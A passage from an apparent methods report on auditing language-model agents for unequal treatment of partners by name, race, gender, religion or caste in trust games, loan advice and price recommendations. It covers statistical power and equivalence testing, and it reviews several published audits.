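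If every name appears equally often in every scenario, the scenario averages cancel out of *b*. The gap may still vary between scenarios, perhaps because the agent treats Washington worse over a loan but not over a bicycle. If the standard deviation of that variation is $0.10, using five scenarios adds an uncertainty of 0.10/√5, or about $0.045, that adding names or runs will not remove. The model then needs an extra term that lets the gap differ by scenario.

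Mixed models can fail when there are few names or scenarios. A simulated example in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) used four prompts and estimated a variance of 0.053, with a confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.996. One of Vohra and Ravikiran's mixed models attributed variation to names, which it could not separate from race, so its interval was far too wide. Reporting the simple difference next to the model's estimate makes such failures easy to spot.

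### Why more runs cannot replace more names

Suppose an audit of the trust game uses two groups of 20 names, with 100 runs per name. The true averages for different names in the same group vary with a standard deviation of $0.30, and the runs for a single name vary with a standard deviation of $1.20. With *N* names per group and *R* runs per name, the standard error of the disparity is

√[2 × (0.30²/*N* + 1.20²/(*N* × *R*))]

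For 20 names and 100 runs, the first term in the inner brackets is 0.0045 and the second is 0.00072, so the standard error is about $0.10. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true disparity that the audit would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. It equals 2.80 standard errors, or about $0.29 here, where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 (for a 5% significance level) and 0.84 (for 80% power).

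| Names per group | Runs per name | Total calls | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 40 | $0.391 | $1.10 |
| 20 | 100 | 4,000 | $0.102 | $0.29 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 | $0.096 | $0.27 |
| 80 | 25 | 4,000 | $0.061 | $0.17 |

The first hundred runs per name lower the standard error a great deal, but the next nine hundred lower it only from $0.102 to $0.096 and multiply the cost by ten. More runs shrink only the second term, which comes from variation between runs. Even with infinitely many runs, the standard error would be $0.095, because the auditor would know the averages for these 40 names exactly but would still have seen only 20 names from each group. Spreading the original 4,000 calls over 80 names per group lowers the standard error to $0.061. Using expected values from token probabilities has the same limit as adding runs, because it also removes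 only the variation between runs.

An auditor who ignored the names and treated the 2,000 runs in each group as independent would calculate a standard error of $0.04, but the estimate would still vary by $0.10 from one set of names to another. Even if the two groups had the same average over all possible names, about 45% of such audits would report a statistically significant gap.

This error is common. Wei and colleagues paired 17 senders' names with 17 receivers' names and analysed the 272 predictions in each condition as separate observations. Each receiver's name appears 16 times, so their significance tests probably overstate the evidence. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of language models as peer reviewers, collected 402,500 responses but used only four names for each combination of race and gender. If names varied as much there as in the invented example, the standard error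 for comparing two such combinations could not fall below $0.21. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

The small standard error would be about right if the auditor wanted to know only whether the agent treats these 40 names differently, because the variation between names would then be part of the answer and not a source of error. But an audit of discrimination is nearly always about people whose names are not on the list. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a fixed set of problems and new ones in tests of programming ability. In its data, pooling all the runs gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as they should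 be for the fixed set.

Names cost money too, because somebody has to find and validate them. Zhou and colleagues derive a rule for balancing the cost of names against the cost of calls. In the invented example, the best number of runs per name is 4 × √*c*, where *c* is the cost of adding one name divided by the cost of one call. Twenty-five runs per name is best if a new name costs as much as 39 calls, and a hundred is best only if it costs as much as 625 calls.

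The two standard deviations should come from a pilot of the same model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns against taking them from studies of people, since language models usually vary much less. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs per item were enough to estimate how much of the variation comes from each source, but a pilot with only a few names will give only a rough estimate of the variation between names.

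### Controls and equivalence tests

An audit may find no disparity because it was unable to detect one. The auditor can check this by planting a disparity of known size in the data. For example, the auditor subtracts $0.30 from every amount sent to names in Washington's group and reruns the analysis to see whether the estimate moves by $0.30 and whether the test detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their rankings of emergency patients. Their estimates were 0.48 standard deviations for a planted 0.50, 0.19 for 0.25, 0.08 for 0.10 and 0.03 for 0.05. The last two estimates were not distinguishable from zero, and the published effects that Vohra and Ravikiran were trying to reproduce were of about that size.

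Changing the data tests the analysis but cannot show whether the agent noticed the names. To test both, the auditor can instruct a copy of the agent to send a dollar less to people with certain names and then audit the copy.

A placebo cue checks for the opposite error, finding a disparity where none exists. The auditor can randomly split the 20 names in Becker's group into two sets of ten and compare them as if they were different groups. If the auditor repeats this many times, a sound test will find a gap in about 5% of the splits, while a test that ignored the names would find a gap in nearly half. Vohra and Ravikiran included placebo comparisons of this kind in their audit, and also compared candidates who differed only in a detail such as a hobby.

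To claim that there is no meaningful disparity, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which tests whether the disparity is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The auditor usually concludes that it is if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. Suppose the margin is $0.20 and the audit with 20 names per group estimates a gap of $0.05. The 90% interval runs from −$0.12 to $0.22, so the auditor cannot rule out a gap of $0.20. With 80 names per group and the same estimate, the interval runs from −$0.05 to $0.15, which is within the margin.

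The choice of margin needs to be justified. Vohra and Ravikiran used the disparities published in an earlier study, so that passing the test would contradict that study. Young and Matthews first used one point on a ten-point pain scale, which is half of the clinically meaningful change. They considered this generous for a question about bias, so they also reported results for margins of a half and a quarter of a point. For an agent that handles money, the margin could be a loss per exchange that would matter to a partner if repeated over many exchanges.

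### Many comparisons and registration in advance

Audits often compare several groups, games and models. If an auditor makes 36 independent comparisons at the 5% level and no true disparity exists, the chance of at least one significant result is 84%. Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results. Young and Matthews used Holm's method for the seven comparisons within each model and outcome, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method for all 1,386 comparisons in their second study. Either method must cover every comparison the auditor ran, including those left out of the report. The software library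 *evalci* (2026) does this automatically when it compares models.

No correction helps if the auditor chooses the outcome, the names or the exclusions after seeing the results. The auditor can avoid this by publicly registering these choices, the margin and the list of comparisons before collecting the data. Prompts usually need trial and error first, so *A validity-guided workflow* suggests registering in stages. An auditor could use a pilot to settle the wording and the sample size, register the plan, and then collect new data for the main test.

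The registration should include the analysis code. Young and Matthews did not register their audit, and when they reran the analysis, one corrected *p*-value fell from 0.064 to 0.044 although the data behind it were the same. All the comparisons had drawn on the same stream of random numbers, so adding another model changed the draws for the rest. They then gave each comparison its own fixed random seed and drew 20 times as many random patterns.

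### A protocol for one trust-game audit

1. **Write the task.** The agent is the sender in a trust game with $10 of the user's money, sent in whole dollars and tripled. Write 25 short scenarios with these rules.
2. **Choose the names.** Find 80 first names for each group and check with a survey that people read them as intended. Use the same set of surnames in both groups so that the effects of surnames cancel.
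3. **Run a pilot.** Use ten spare names per group, with three runs each. Check that the agent understands the rules, that its answers vary, and that the two standard deviations are close to those assumed.
4. **Register the plan.** The primary outcome is the average amount sent, with refusals counted as $0. The equivalence margin is $0.20. Include the code and the list of secondary comparisons.
5. **Collect the data.** Send every name once in every scenario, which makes 4,000 calls. Put them in random order, use a new session for each, and keep the model version and temperature fixed. Save every reply in full.
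6. **Test the analysis.** Before comparing the real groups, compare random halves of one group, then plant a gap of $0.20 between the halves and check that the estimate moves by that amount.
7. **Estimate the disparity.** Report the difference between the group averages with a standard error based on names, and the mixed model's estimate next to it. If the 95% interval excludes zero, report a disparity. If the 90% interval lies within $0.20 of zero, report equivalence. A small but real gap can meet both conditions, and a result that meets neither is inconclusive.
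8. **Repeat the calls as a dictator game.** Triple the gifts here too, as Cox did.

If the standard deviations are those in the invented example and the true gap is zero in every scenario, this design would establish equivalence about 90% of the time. A design with the same number of calls but 20 names per group and 100 runs per name would establish it about 25% of the time.

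## Do agents trust or share more with some partners than with others?

In six studies from 2024 to 2026, researchers changed who a language model's partner seemed to be and recorded how much the model sent, offered or recommended. Most found differences, some of them large. But none of the studies used a real person as the partner, and none tested a model newer than GPT-5, which came out in 2025. In two of them, the model only gave a prediction or advice and didn't decide how to treat a partner. The effects also vary widely between models, sometimes in direction as well as size.

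### Race and gender in the games

Wei and colleagues asked three small models from 2023, Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, to predict the outcomes of trust games between named players. The senders were White men in one experiment and Asian women in the other. The receivers were men and women from five racial groups, and each model predicted the outcome of 272 games for every pairing of groups.

When the senders were White men, Phi-2's predicted transfers differed by the receiver's race but not, on average, by gender. When the senders were Asian women, Phi-2 predicted larger transfers to women than to men in all five racial groups. The gap among Hispanic receivers was 1.6 standard deviations, but the standard deviation is small because expected values contain no sampling noise. In Wei and colleagues' printed examples, Phi-2's expected transfers from a Mr. Burns to various Black women all fall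 between $4.52 and $5.13.

The significance tests probably overstate the evidence. If all the variation within a group came from its 17 receivers' names, the 272 games would provide no more information than 17 games, and every t-statistic (the gap divided by its standard error) would be four times too large. The gap among Hispanic receivers would still be significant, with a t-statistic of about 4.8 instead of 19.0. But a reported t-statistic of 6 would fall to 1.5, and that gap could easily be due to chance.

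It is also unclear how much race affected Phi-2's predictions. In the list of Black players used for Phi-2, 27 of the 34 combinations of title and surname had a West African surname, such as Diallo, Mensah or Traore. Phi-2 may have responded to nationality or recent immigration as much as to race. The lists for Llama2 and Mistral contain few such surnames, so differences between the models' results may come from the names on their lists.

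Instruction tuning changed the predictions more than the names did. The base version of Llama2 predicted averages between $4 and $5 for all ten groups of receivers, and the instruction-tuned version predicted averages between $7 and $8. Tuning lowered Mistral's average from between $4 and $5 to between $1 and $2. Differences by race and gender remained statistically significant in the tuned versions, but in Llama2 they must have been smaller than a dollar, because all ten averages were between $7 and $8.

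When Xie and colleagues had models play the sender as invented characters, GPT-4 sent women 55 cents more and men 21 cents less than it sent a player of unstated gender. Most of the other models also sent more to women. The researchers changed only one thing in the game's instructions, replacing "player" with "male player" or "female player". The comparison is clean but artificial, because the instructions told the model it did not know who the male player was. A bare label probably draws more attention to gender than a name at the end of a message would.

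The paper gives no significance test for the gender gap, but its other results allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The $0.60 difference between GPT-4's trust and dictator games had a one-sided *p*-value of 0.05, which implies a standard error of about $0.36. If the $0.76 gender gap has a similar standard error, its 95% confidence interval runs from about $0.05 to $1.50. The gap is therefore probably real for these 53 characters, but it could be close to zero or about twice as large as reported.

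A later study of the ultimatum game found much smaller differences. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, had Google's Gemma-7B play as a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly. The sum to divide ranged from 2 to 10, and the model played each version 100 times. Average offers were between 46% and 48% for every pairing of male and female players, a difference of at most 20 cents on a sum of $10. Part of that difference may come from the proposer's gender rather than the partner's.

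Corazzini and colleagues report no test of the difference in offers. Each pairing has about 900 offers, from 100 repetitions of nine sums. Offers for a given sum had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 percentage points, so each average has a standard error of about a quarter of a point. A difference of two points would be too large for chance, but it would still be between one Joseph and one Kelly, played by one small model. Offers also varied somewhat more when the responder was a woman, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points against 6.0 for men, so two groups can receive nearly the same average offer while one faces less predictable offers.

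The study also reports the lowest offers that male and female responders accepted, which were almost identical. These figures reflect how Gemma plays a man or a woman, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat one.

### Advice about loans, trips and babysitters

In the largest of the six studies, *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) asked models for advice. They ran 43,200 conversations with models from OpenAI and Google and put the same questions to 1,000 people. In the loan scenario, a user tells the model about a friend who wants to start a business. The user gives the friend's age (20, 40 or 60), gender and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), and describes the friend as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. The model first comments on the friend's chances of success and must then name an exact loan amount.

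In the other scenarios, the user asks how much to donate to a friend's charity, how many days to travel with a guide, how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter, or how far to trust a senior manager. In all of these conversations, the model only answers the user's question and lends nothing itself. Each scenario has 144 versions of the description, and five models answered each version 12 times.

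The supplementary tables give the following differences in the recommended loan. Figures in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Friend described as | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male, not female | +$5,415 | +$2,676 | +$7,302 | +$1,912 | +$7,684 | (−$4,270) |
| Jewish, not Christian | (+$3,017) | +$1,749 | +$13,860 | +$2,619 | +$13,094 | (+$4,518) |
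| Muslim, not Christian | −$6,156 | −$4,955 | (−$554) | (−$275) | (+$925) | (+$3,746) |
| Aged 60, not 20 | +$23,155 | +$16,626 | +$34,683 | +$10,788 | +$14,517 | (−$4,174) |

All five models recommended more for a man than for a woman, by about $5,000 on average. For GPT-5, being male had about a third of the effect of an extra point of competence on a five-point scale, which added $16,524. Four models recommended significantly more for a Jewish friend than for a Christian one, and two recommended significantly less for a Muslim friend. Age had the largest effect. The main text labels the two Google models as Gemini 2.5, but the supplementary tables for loans, donations and trips list the older versions shown here.

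A model might lend more to a 60-year-old man than to a 20-year-old woman because it assumes he plans a bigger business and needs more money to start it, not because it trusts him more. The scenario does not say what the business is or how much it would cost, so the model can fill in these details based on what it associates with the friend's age and gender. An audit could prevent this by stating that every friend needs $20,000 for the same shop.

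The regressions behind these figures may also hide part of the effect of identity. They control for the model's own ratings of the friend's competence, benevolence and integrity, which it gave after naming the amount. If GPT-5 rated men a tenth of a point more competent than women with the same description, the regression would attribute about $1,650 of the extra money lent to men to competence rather than gender. If it rated women higher, the regression would exaggerate the gender gap. These controls are unnecessary because the design gives every description equally often to each gender, age and religion, so subtracting the average loan for women from the average for men would give the full difference.

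Lerman and Dover conclude that the models are more biased than people. They are probably right about age in the loan scenario, but the human sample is too small to support the claim for gender and religion. About 200 people answered in each scenario, once each, compared with about 1,700 answers per model. People recommended $4,518 more for a Jewish friend than for a Christian one, a bigger difference than three of the five models showed, but their answers varied so much that this difference could be due to chance. In the donation scenario, people's amounts had no detectable relation even to how competent or honest they thought the friend was, so the study would probably have missed an effect of religion too.

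Several scenarios produced little difference. For babysitters, gaps by gender, religion and age were under 15 minutes in every model. For the senior manager, where the model filled in a trust questionnaire, the largest significant gap was 0.06 points on a five-point scale. GPT-5 showed no significant differences for travel guides, but three other models recommended fewer days with a male guide, with gaps ranging from about one day in Gemini 1.5 Pro to 12 in Gemini 2 Flash. The user in that scenario is a young woman planning a dangerous journey through remote places, so the advice may reflect a belief about her safety.

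The money scenarios may show larger gaps because their answers have no natural limit. A weak association can change a loan by thousands of dollars, whereas a babysitter can only work so many hours in a day. But each scenario uses only one story, and repeating it doesn't show whether a different story about a loan would give the same result.

### People and machines as partners

Models also change their offers depending on whether the partner is a person or another AI. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) ran the ultimatum game with six models and sums from $10 to $10,000. The model divided money between itself and a partner in half of the prompts, and advised a user who was making the offer in the other half. The partner was described only as a person or an AI model.

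The table shows how much the offered share changed, in percentage points, when the partner was a person instead of an AI. Each figure for advice is the sum of two coefficients in Araujo and Uhlig's regression.

| Model | Playing for itself | Advising a user |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | +20.0 | +36.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −7.5 | −39.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | +10.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +32.5 | +1.4 |
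| Llama 3.3 70B | −21.7 | +14.8 |
| Mistral 7B | +15.0 | +0.6 |

Most of these effects are far larger than the two-point range that Corazzini and colleagues found for gender. A model's advice can also be a poor predictor of how it acts. Playing for itself with $10, Llama 3.3 offered nearly all of it to another AI and about 80% to a person. When advising a user, it recommended offering about 10% to an AI and 25% to a person. An audit of its advice alone would therefore suggest that the model favours people, even though it offered more to AIs in its own play.

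Offering a person more can be good strategy because people often reject low offers. GPT-5 mini offered about 7% of $10 to another AI and 18% to a person, as a player might if it expected the AI to accept anything. Fear of rejection cannot be the main reason for offers above half, such as the 71% that the small Llama model gave another AI. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that the models gave up more of the money they could have earned when the responder was human, which also suggests that strategy doesn't fully explain their offers. With $10 to split, Gemma 3 gave users the poor strategic advice to offer an AI about a third and a person next to nothing, although people usually refuse such low offers.

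These results come from only one wording for each combination of player and adviser. Araujo and Uhlig also discarded replies that were incomplete or whose amounts did not add up, which could distort the comparison if such replies were more common for one type of partner.

In trust games run by Xie and colleagues, most models also sent more money to people than to other language models. Vicuna-33b sent 40 cents more to a person, and 84 cents less to a language model, than to a partner whose type was not stated. Some of the gap may come from the word "complicated", because the prompts differed in more than the partner's type. The prompt for an artificial partner described it as a "complicated LLM", while the prompt for a human partner kept the original game and added that the other player was a real person.

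### Mistrust or less generosity?

None of the six studies lets us subtract dictator-game gifts from trust-game transfers for different partners. Xie and colleagues came closest by running both games, but they varied gender only in the trust game. Their figures do allow a rough check. GPT-4 gave $6.30 in the dictator game to a player of unstated gender. If it would have given the same amount to men and women, the prospect of repayment added $1.15 to what it sent women and $0.39 to what it sent men. This could reflect a threefold difference in trust, but greater generosity towards women is at least as plausible an explanation. Running the dictator game with the same two gender labels would be an easy way to find out.

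The loan and donation scenarios in Lerman and Dover seem to allow a similar comparison, because a borrower repays and a charity does not. GPT-5 recommended a loan $6,156 smaller for a Muslim friend than for a Christian one, but a donation $113 larger. The loan was $5,415 larger for men than for women, and the donation was about the same. These results might suggest that GPT-5 treats Muslims and women as less likely to repay but is not less generous to them.

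The comparison doesn't support this. The friend who runs the charity receives the donations and decides how to spend them, so a donor must also trust the friend. A charity and a business require different skills and amounts of money, and the effect of any association with religion or gender may differ between them. The reversal does show that a model's treatment of a group in one kind of exchange can be a poor guide to its treatment of the same group in another.

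### How small differences add up

A partner may deal with the same agent many times, so a small difference in each exchange could grow. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, studied this with simulated groups of 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. These invented labels gave no information about how an agent would behave. The design follows a well-known 1971 experiment in which people favoured their own group even though the groups were arbitrary.

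In each turn, one agent acted towards a randomly chosen partner. It could compliment the partner, cooperate, offer an alliance, remain neutral, gossip or criticise. Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters under three conditions: partners' labels hidden, labels visible, and labels visible with a limited supply of the most valuable friendly actions. Each model ran 20 times in each condition, for a total of 360 simulations of 500 turns each.

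Agents from all six models favoured their own group when the labels were visible, but treated both groups alike when the labels were hidden. Llama 3.1 complimented its own group 11.9 percentage points more often than the other group, which more often got a neutral reply. In one example, a Qwen3 agent from the Kappa group met a Tilon agent and then another Kappa agent. It trusted both equally, but greeted the Tilon agent neutrally and complimented the Kappa agent. A general liking for the word "Kappa" could not explain the overall results, because it would help one group as much as it hurt the other.

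The growth over time comes from the rules of the simulation. Each agent had a trust score between 0 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0.5, and the program updated the scores automatically. A compliment added 0.15 to the two agents' trust in each other, cooperation added 0.20, and a neutral reply changed nothing. After 500 turns, agents' trust in their own group was higher than their trust in the other group by 0.014 (OLMo 2) to 0.100 (Qwen3).

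A short calculation shows how this happens. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair meets about 2.6 times. If Δ is the trust that a friendly action adds, and *g* is how much more often agents choose it for their own group, then

gap in trust ≈ (turns ÷ pairs) × Δ × *g*

With compliments and a 10-point difference, this gives 2.6 × 0.15 × 0.10, or about 0.04. Llama's difference of 11.9 points gives 0.047, somewhat above the measured 0.033. The measured value may be lower partly because trust cannot exceed 1.

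Lee also ran the update rules without any language model and reports that a 10-point difference produces a trust gap of 0.119, three times the figure from this calculation. That number does not fit the main results, because it would imply a gap of about 0.14 for Llama, more than four times the gap in the simulation. Lee reports a closer match, but that comparison uses Llama's difference in compliments from the condition with limited actions, where it was smaller, and its trust gap from the condition without limits.

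On either calculation, the final gap depends as much on the program as on the models. Doubling the value of a compliment would roughly double the gap even if no agent changed its behaviour, at least until scores reached the upper limit. The agents also saw their trust scores in every turn, so early differences could have made later behaviour more unequal. Comparing the agents' choices in early and late turns would test this better than tracking the trust gap, which would keep growing even if their behaviour stayed the same.

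When Lee linked every pair of simulated agents whose average trust in each other reached 0.6, the links clustered by label in only two of the six models, Qwen3 and Falcon. Limiting the supply of friendly actions did not significantly increase favouritism in any model, and favouritism fell in several.

The agents may have favoured their own group because the prompt made groups look important. It gave each agent's group and its partner's on separate lines, with few other details about the scene, and put a group label beside every name in the list of trust scores. When Lee removed the labels from the list but kept the two lines, 34% to 80% of the effect remained, depending on the model. Some agents also assumed a conflict that the prompt never mentioned, such as a Qwen3 agent that explained a neutral reply by writing "Since we are from rival groups".

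Telling the agents that their groups were competing did not generally widen the gap in trust. Llama's gap fell from 0.033 to 0.004, and Gemma's and Mistral's also shrank to almost nothing. With these instructions, the three models complimented nearly everyone, which left little room for unequal treatment. The agents gave up nothing by being friendly, so the experiment doesn't show whom they would favour if generosity required a sacrifice.

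An auditor could easily miss this kind of favouritism. When the labels became visible, each action's share of Llama's behaviour changed by at most 0.6 percentage points, and no model criticised or gossiped more. A paired audit would detect the favouritism, but a log that counts compliments without recording who received them would look almost the same with or without visible labels.

All the partners in these simulations were other agents, and their trust rose after a compliment whether or not they would have chosen to trust the sender. A person who gets a cool reply can complain, argue or take their business elsewhere. How far differences grow for people would depend on the rules of the agent's system. Suppose the bicycle seller's agent asks new buyers for a deposit and waives it after one completed sale. If it turns Washington away slightly more often than Becker at the first attempt, Washington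 will take longer on average to complete a first sale and will face the deposit more often, even if the agent applies the deposit rule equally to both.

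## Do agents offer or recommend different prices?

Language models have recommended different prices depending on the name or group of the other party in a sale. The largest gaps in dollars come from older models that had to estimate what an item was worth, and most of these gaps shrank when the prompt stated a value. Nearly all of this evidence concerns advice or a single recommended price, and only a few studies follow a negotiation through to a deal.

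### Advice on what to pay a seller

Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 what initial offer a user should make for a bicycle, a car or a house, changing only the seller's name. They used 40 names, ten for each combination of race (Black or white) and gender. The surname was always Becker for white sellers and Washington for Black sellers. Each question came in three versions. The first gave no details about the item, the second described it (the bicycle was a 2021 Trek Verve 3 Disc), and the third added an estimate of its value. The full audit, which also covered similar questions about hiring, elections, chess and sport, had 42 templates and 168,000 responses.

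The table shows the average first offer that GPT-4 recommended.

| Item and information given | Black sellers | White sellers | Male sellers | Female sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, no details | $74 | $154 | $156 | $71 |
| Bicycle, described | $338 | $342 | $345 | $334 |
| Bicycle, described and valued at $500 | $394 | $394 | $395 | $393 |
| Car, no details | $16,410 | $18,718 | $17,770 | $17,357 |
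| Car, described | $8,175 | $8,199 | $8,278 | $8,096 |
| Car, described and valued at $15,000 | $12,315 | $12,461 | $12,367 | $12,409 |
| House, no details | $351,640 | $348,488 | $372,145 | $327,982 |
| House, described | $275,710 | $302,528 | $283,536 | $294,703 |
| House, described and valued at $500,000 | $449,412 | $449,675 | $449,562 | $449,525 |

When given no other details, GPT-4 recommended offering Black sellers less than half as much as white sellers for a bicycle. The gap for a car was larger in dollars ($2,308) but smaller in proportion (about 12%). Most of the bicycle gap came from white men, whose recommended offers averaged $226, compared with $81 for white women, $86 for Black men and $61 for Black women. The white men and white women shared the surname Becker, so the surname alone cannot explain the men's higher average.

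When a question doesn't specify the bicycle, the model has to guess what kind the seller owns. Naming the bicycle's make and model reduced the racial gap from $80 to $4, so most of the original gap probably came from assumptions about the bicycle rather than a judgement that a Black seller would accept less for the same one.

Describing the house made the racial gap wider. With no details, the recommended offers were about $3,000 higher for Black sellers, a difference that could be due to chance. When the question described a three-bedroom home in Austin, Texas, built in 1970, offers to Black sellers were $26,818 lower. Some of GPT-4's replies included the assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot. A bicycle's make and model largely determine its value, but a house's size and city don't identify its neighbourhood, which GPT-4 seems to have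 inferred from the seller's name.

Stating the item's value in the question removed most of the gaps. Psychologists call the influence of a number on a later judgement anchoring. With the value stated, the racial gap was zero for the bicycle and $263 for the house. GPT-4 recommended about 79% of the stated value for the bicycle, 83% for the car and 90% for the house, as if it applied a customary discount and had little left to estimate.

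The car was a partial exception, with a racial gap of $146 when the question stated a value and $24 when it gave only the description. The confidence intervals for the two averages behind the $146 gap do not overlap, but they may be too narrow because Salinas and colleagues appear to have calculated them from individual responses rather than names. Either way, the $146 gap is about 1% of the price.

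Advice based on an anchor is also no fairer than the anchor. If a website undervalues homes in a mostly Black neighbourhood, a model that recommends 90% of the website's estimate passes the error on to the seller.

Salinas and colleagues found broadly similar results in five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these gaps are poor evidence about the gaps in current models. The version with a stated value is closest to an ordinary sale, because people who haggle over a marketplace listing usually see an asking price.

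### A car price from a list of ten

In October 2026, Imperatrice and colleagues reported almost no gap in the prices recommended by Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a set of options instead of writing text. They asked it what opening price to offer a car customer, a 30-year-old systems analyst at a bank who lived in an affluent part of Chicago and had independent financing. Jev assigned probabilities to ten prices from $28,750 to $30,895. Each time, the customer had one of 125 names, which suggested Black, white or Hispanic men and women. The researchers tested each name 100 times alone and 100 times with a label such as "a Hispanic man", for a total of 25,000 responses.

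The average price for each response is the mean of the ten prices, weighted by their probabilities. The averages for the six groups were within $11 of one another with names alone, and within about $20 with labels. Only one of the four price differences between Black or Hispanic customers and white customers was clearly different from zero. With labels, the average price was $12.30 lower for Black customers than for white customers, a difference of 0.04% of the price. This is the opposite of the result in the Chicago showrooms, where Black customers were offered higher prices than white customers.

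Few customers would notice a difference of $12.30. If the ten prices are evenly spaced, they are about $238 apart, and moving about five percentage points of probability from one price to the next lower one would produce that difference. The most likely price hardly changed. Jev's documentation warns against using its scores to work out exact values between the options, so the $12.30 is better read as an index than as a sum anyone would pay.

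The list of prices may have narrowed the gap by acting as an anchor, though this is an inference because Imperatrice and colleagues did not ask for a price without a list. The options implied that the car was worth about $30,000, and no two answers could differ by more than about 7%. Jev also responds to numbers that carry no information. In another experiment, the researchers gave Jev the total of two dice before describing a shoplifting case. Its average sentence for the same offence was 6.34 months after a total of 2 and 6.81 months after a total of 12. However, the list left room for a gap as large as the $935 between Black and white men in the Chicago showrooms.

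The scenario may have hidden a disparity in two other ways. It stated the customer's job, neighbourhood and financing, which a seller might otherwise guess from a name. It also closely follows a famous study, and Jev's answers to famous problems don't always predict its answers to new ones. Jev solved a classic probability problem correctly in all 500 attempts, then got a reworded version wrong in all 500.

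Black names or labels went with lower prices in GPT-4's advice about cars and bicycles and, very slightly, in Jev's. Lower prices hurt the people in the GPT-4 study, who were selling, and helped those in the Jev study, who were buying. A model that associated Black people with lower prices would produce both results. An audit would need to test the same names as both buyers and sellers to distinguish this association from favouring or disfavouring a group.

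A gap of $12.30 for one model, one car and one kind of customer does not show that the problem has gone away. Other recent models have given much less consistent advice about prices.

### Quotes for clients in India

*RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 39,150 questions. Most of the questions are about the user's own pay. In the rest, a freelance software developer asks how much to charge for a website, an app or search optimisation. Half of these pricing questions mention the developer's identity and half mention the client's, as in "a client who is female". The client is the partner in the exchange, so only the 3,132 questions that mention the client's identity (8% of the total) concern the treatment of partners. The questions use 87 labels for caste, religion, region, gender, disability and the kind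 of place a person comes from, and every question appears in both English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English.

Answers to questions that differed only in the label were 20.2% apart on average. The average gap ranged from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. These averages cover every type of question and ignore which group received the higher amount. A model with unstable answers can therefore have a large average gap without favouring any group. Suppose a model quotes ₹20,000 for a website under half of all wordings and ₹24,000 under the other half, with neither price more common for any group. Its quotes for two questions that differ only in the client's group would then differ half the time, by 18%, so the average gap would be 9%.

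Several results suggest that instability explains a large part of the 20.2%. In English, GPT-5.4's average gap was between 17% and 22% for all six types of label, including 19% for caste, whereas the gaps between models were much wider. The ranking of the groups also depended on how the developer phrased the question. When Nair and colleagues compared the least similar phrasings, the rankings had an average correlation of only about 0.3 in English, and close to zero for DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B. Every question contained one of the 87 labels, so the study did not measure how much an unrelated detail, such as the client liking cricket, would move the price.

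Models still frequently recommended charging a client from one of India's largest cities more than a client from a village for the same work. The question gave no budget, so the advice presumably rests on a belief about people from villages. A developer might set prices this way on purpose, expecting the city client to have a bigger budget, but a rural client with plenty of money would get the same discount.

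In several models and types of question, people with an intellectual disability received lower figures than people with no disability. A lower figure is a loss when it is the user's salary or fee, but a saving when it is the client's bill. Averaging the two would make little sense, so there is good reason to vary the developer's and client's identities separately.

The effects of religion and gender depended on the model. Across all question types, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave higher figures for Jains and lower ones for Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7's figures differed little by religion. Kimi K2.5 gave its highest figures for non-binary people and its lowest for men. A developer who switched models could therefore unintentionally change which clients paid more.

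These questions state the label outright, but few clients begin a message by stating their caste or religion. Names and places are more common cues, but RupeeBias does not test how the same models respond to them.

### After the opening offer

Advice on a first offer matters because the first offer can influence the final price. In simulated haggling between two copies of GPT-4o, *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that buyers agreed to higher prices when the seller opened high. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller hoped for $2,550 and the buyer for $1,530. The seller opened at $2,750, and they settled on $2,450. In a similar negotiation with the reasoning model o1 as the buyer, o1 kept pushing towards its own target. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found that higher first prices generally led to higher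 final prices. Final prices were lower when the buyer made the first offer, so an audit should keep the order the same for every partner.

An agent can open with the same price for two buyers and still treat them differently. Suppose an agent offers the bicycle to both Becker and Washington for $120. Each man would pay up to $110 but holds out for $100, and the owner would accept as little as $80. The agent lowers its price by $10 a turn for Becker and by $5 a turn for Washington. Each time either man hears a price above $100, there is a 20% chance that he gives up and buys another bicycle.

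| | Becker | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Opening price | $120 | $120 |
| Prices above $100 that he hears | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of a deal | 64% | 41% |
| Price if they make a deal | $100 | $100 |
| His average gain | $6.40 | $4.10 |
| Owner's average gain | $12.80 | $8.19 |

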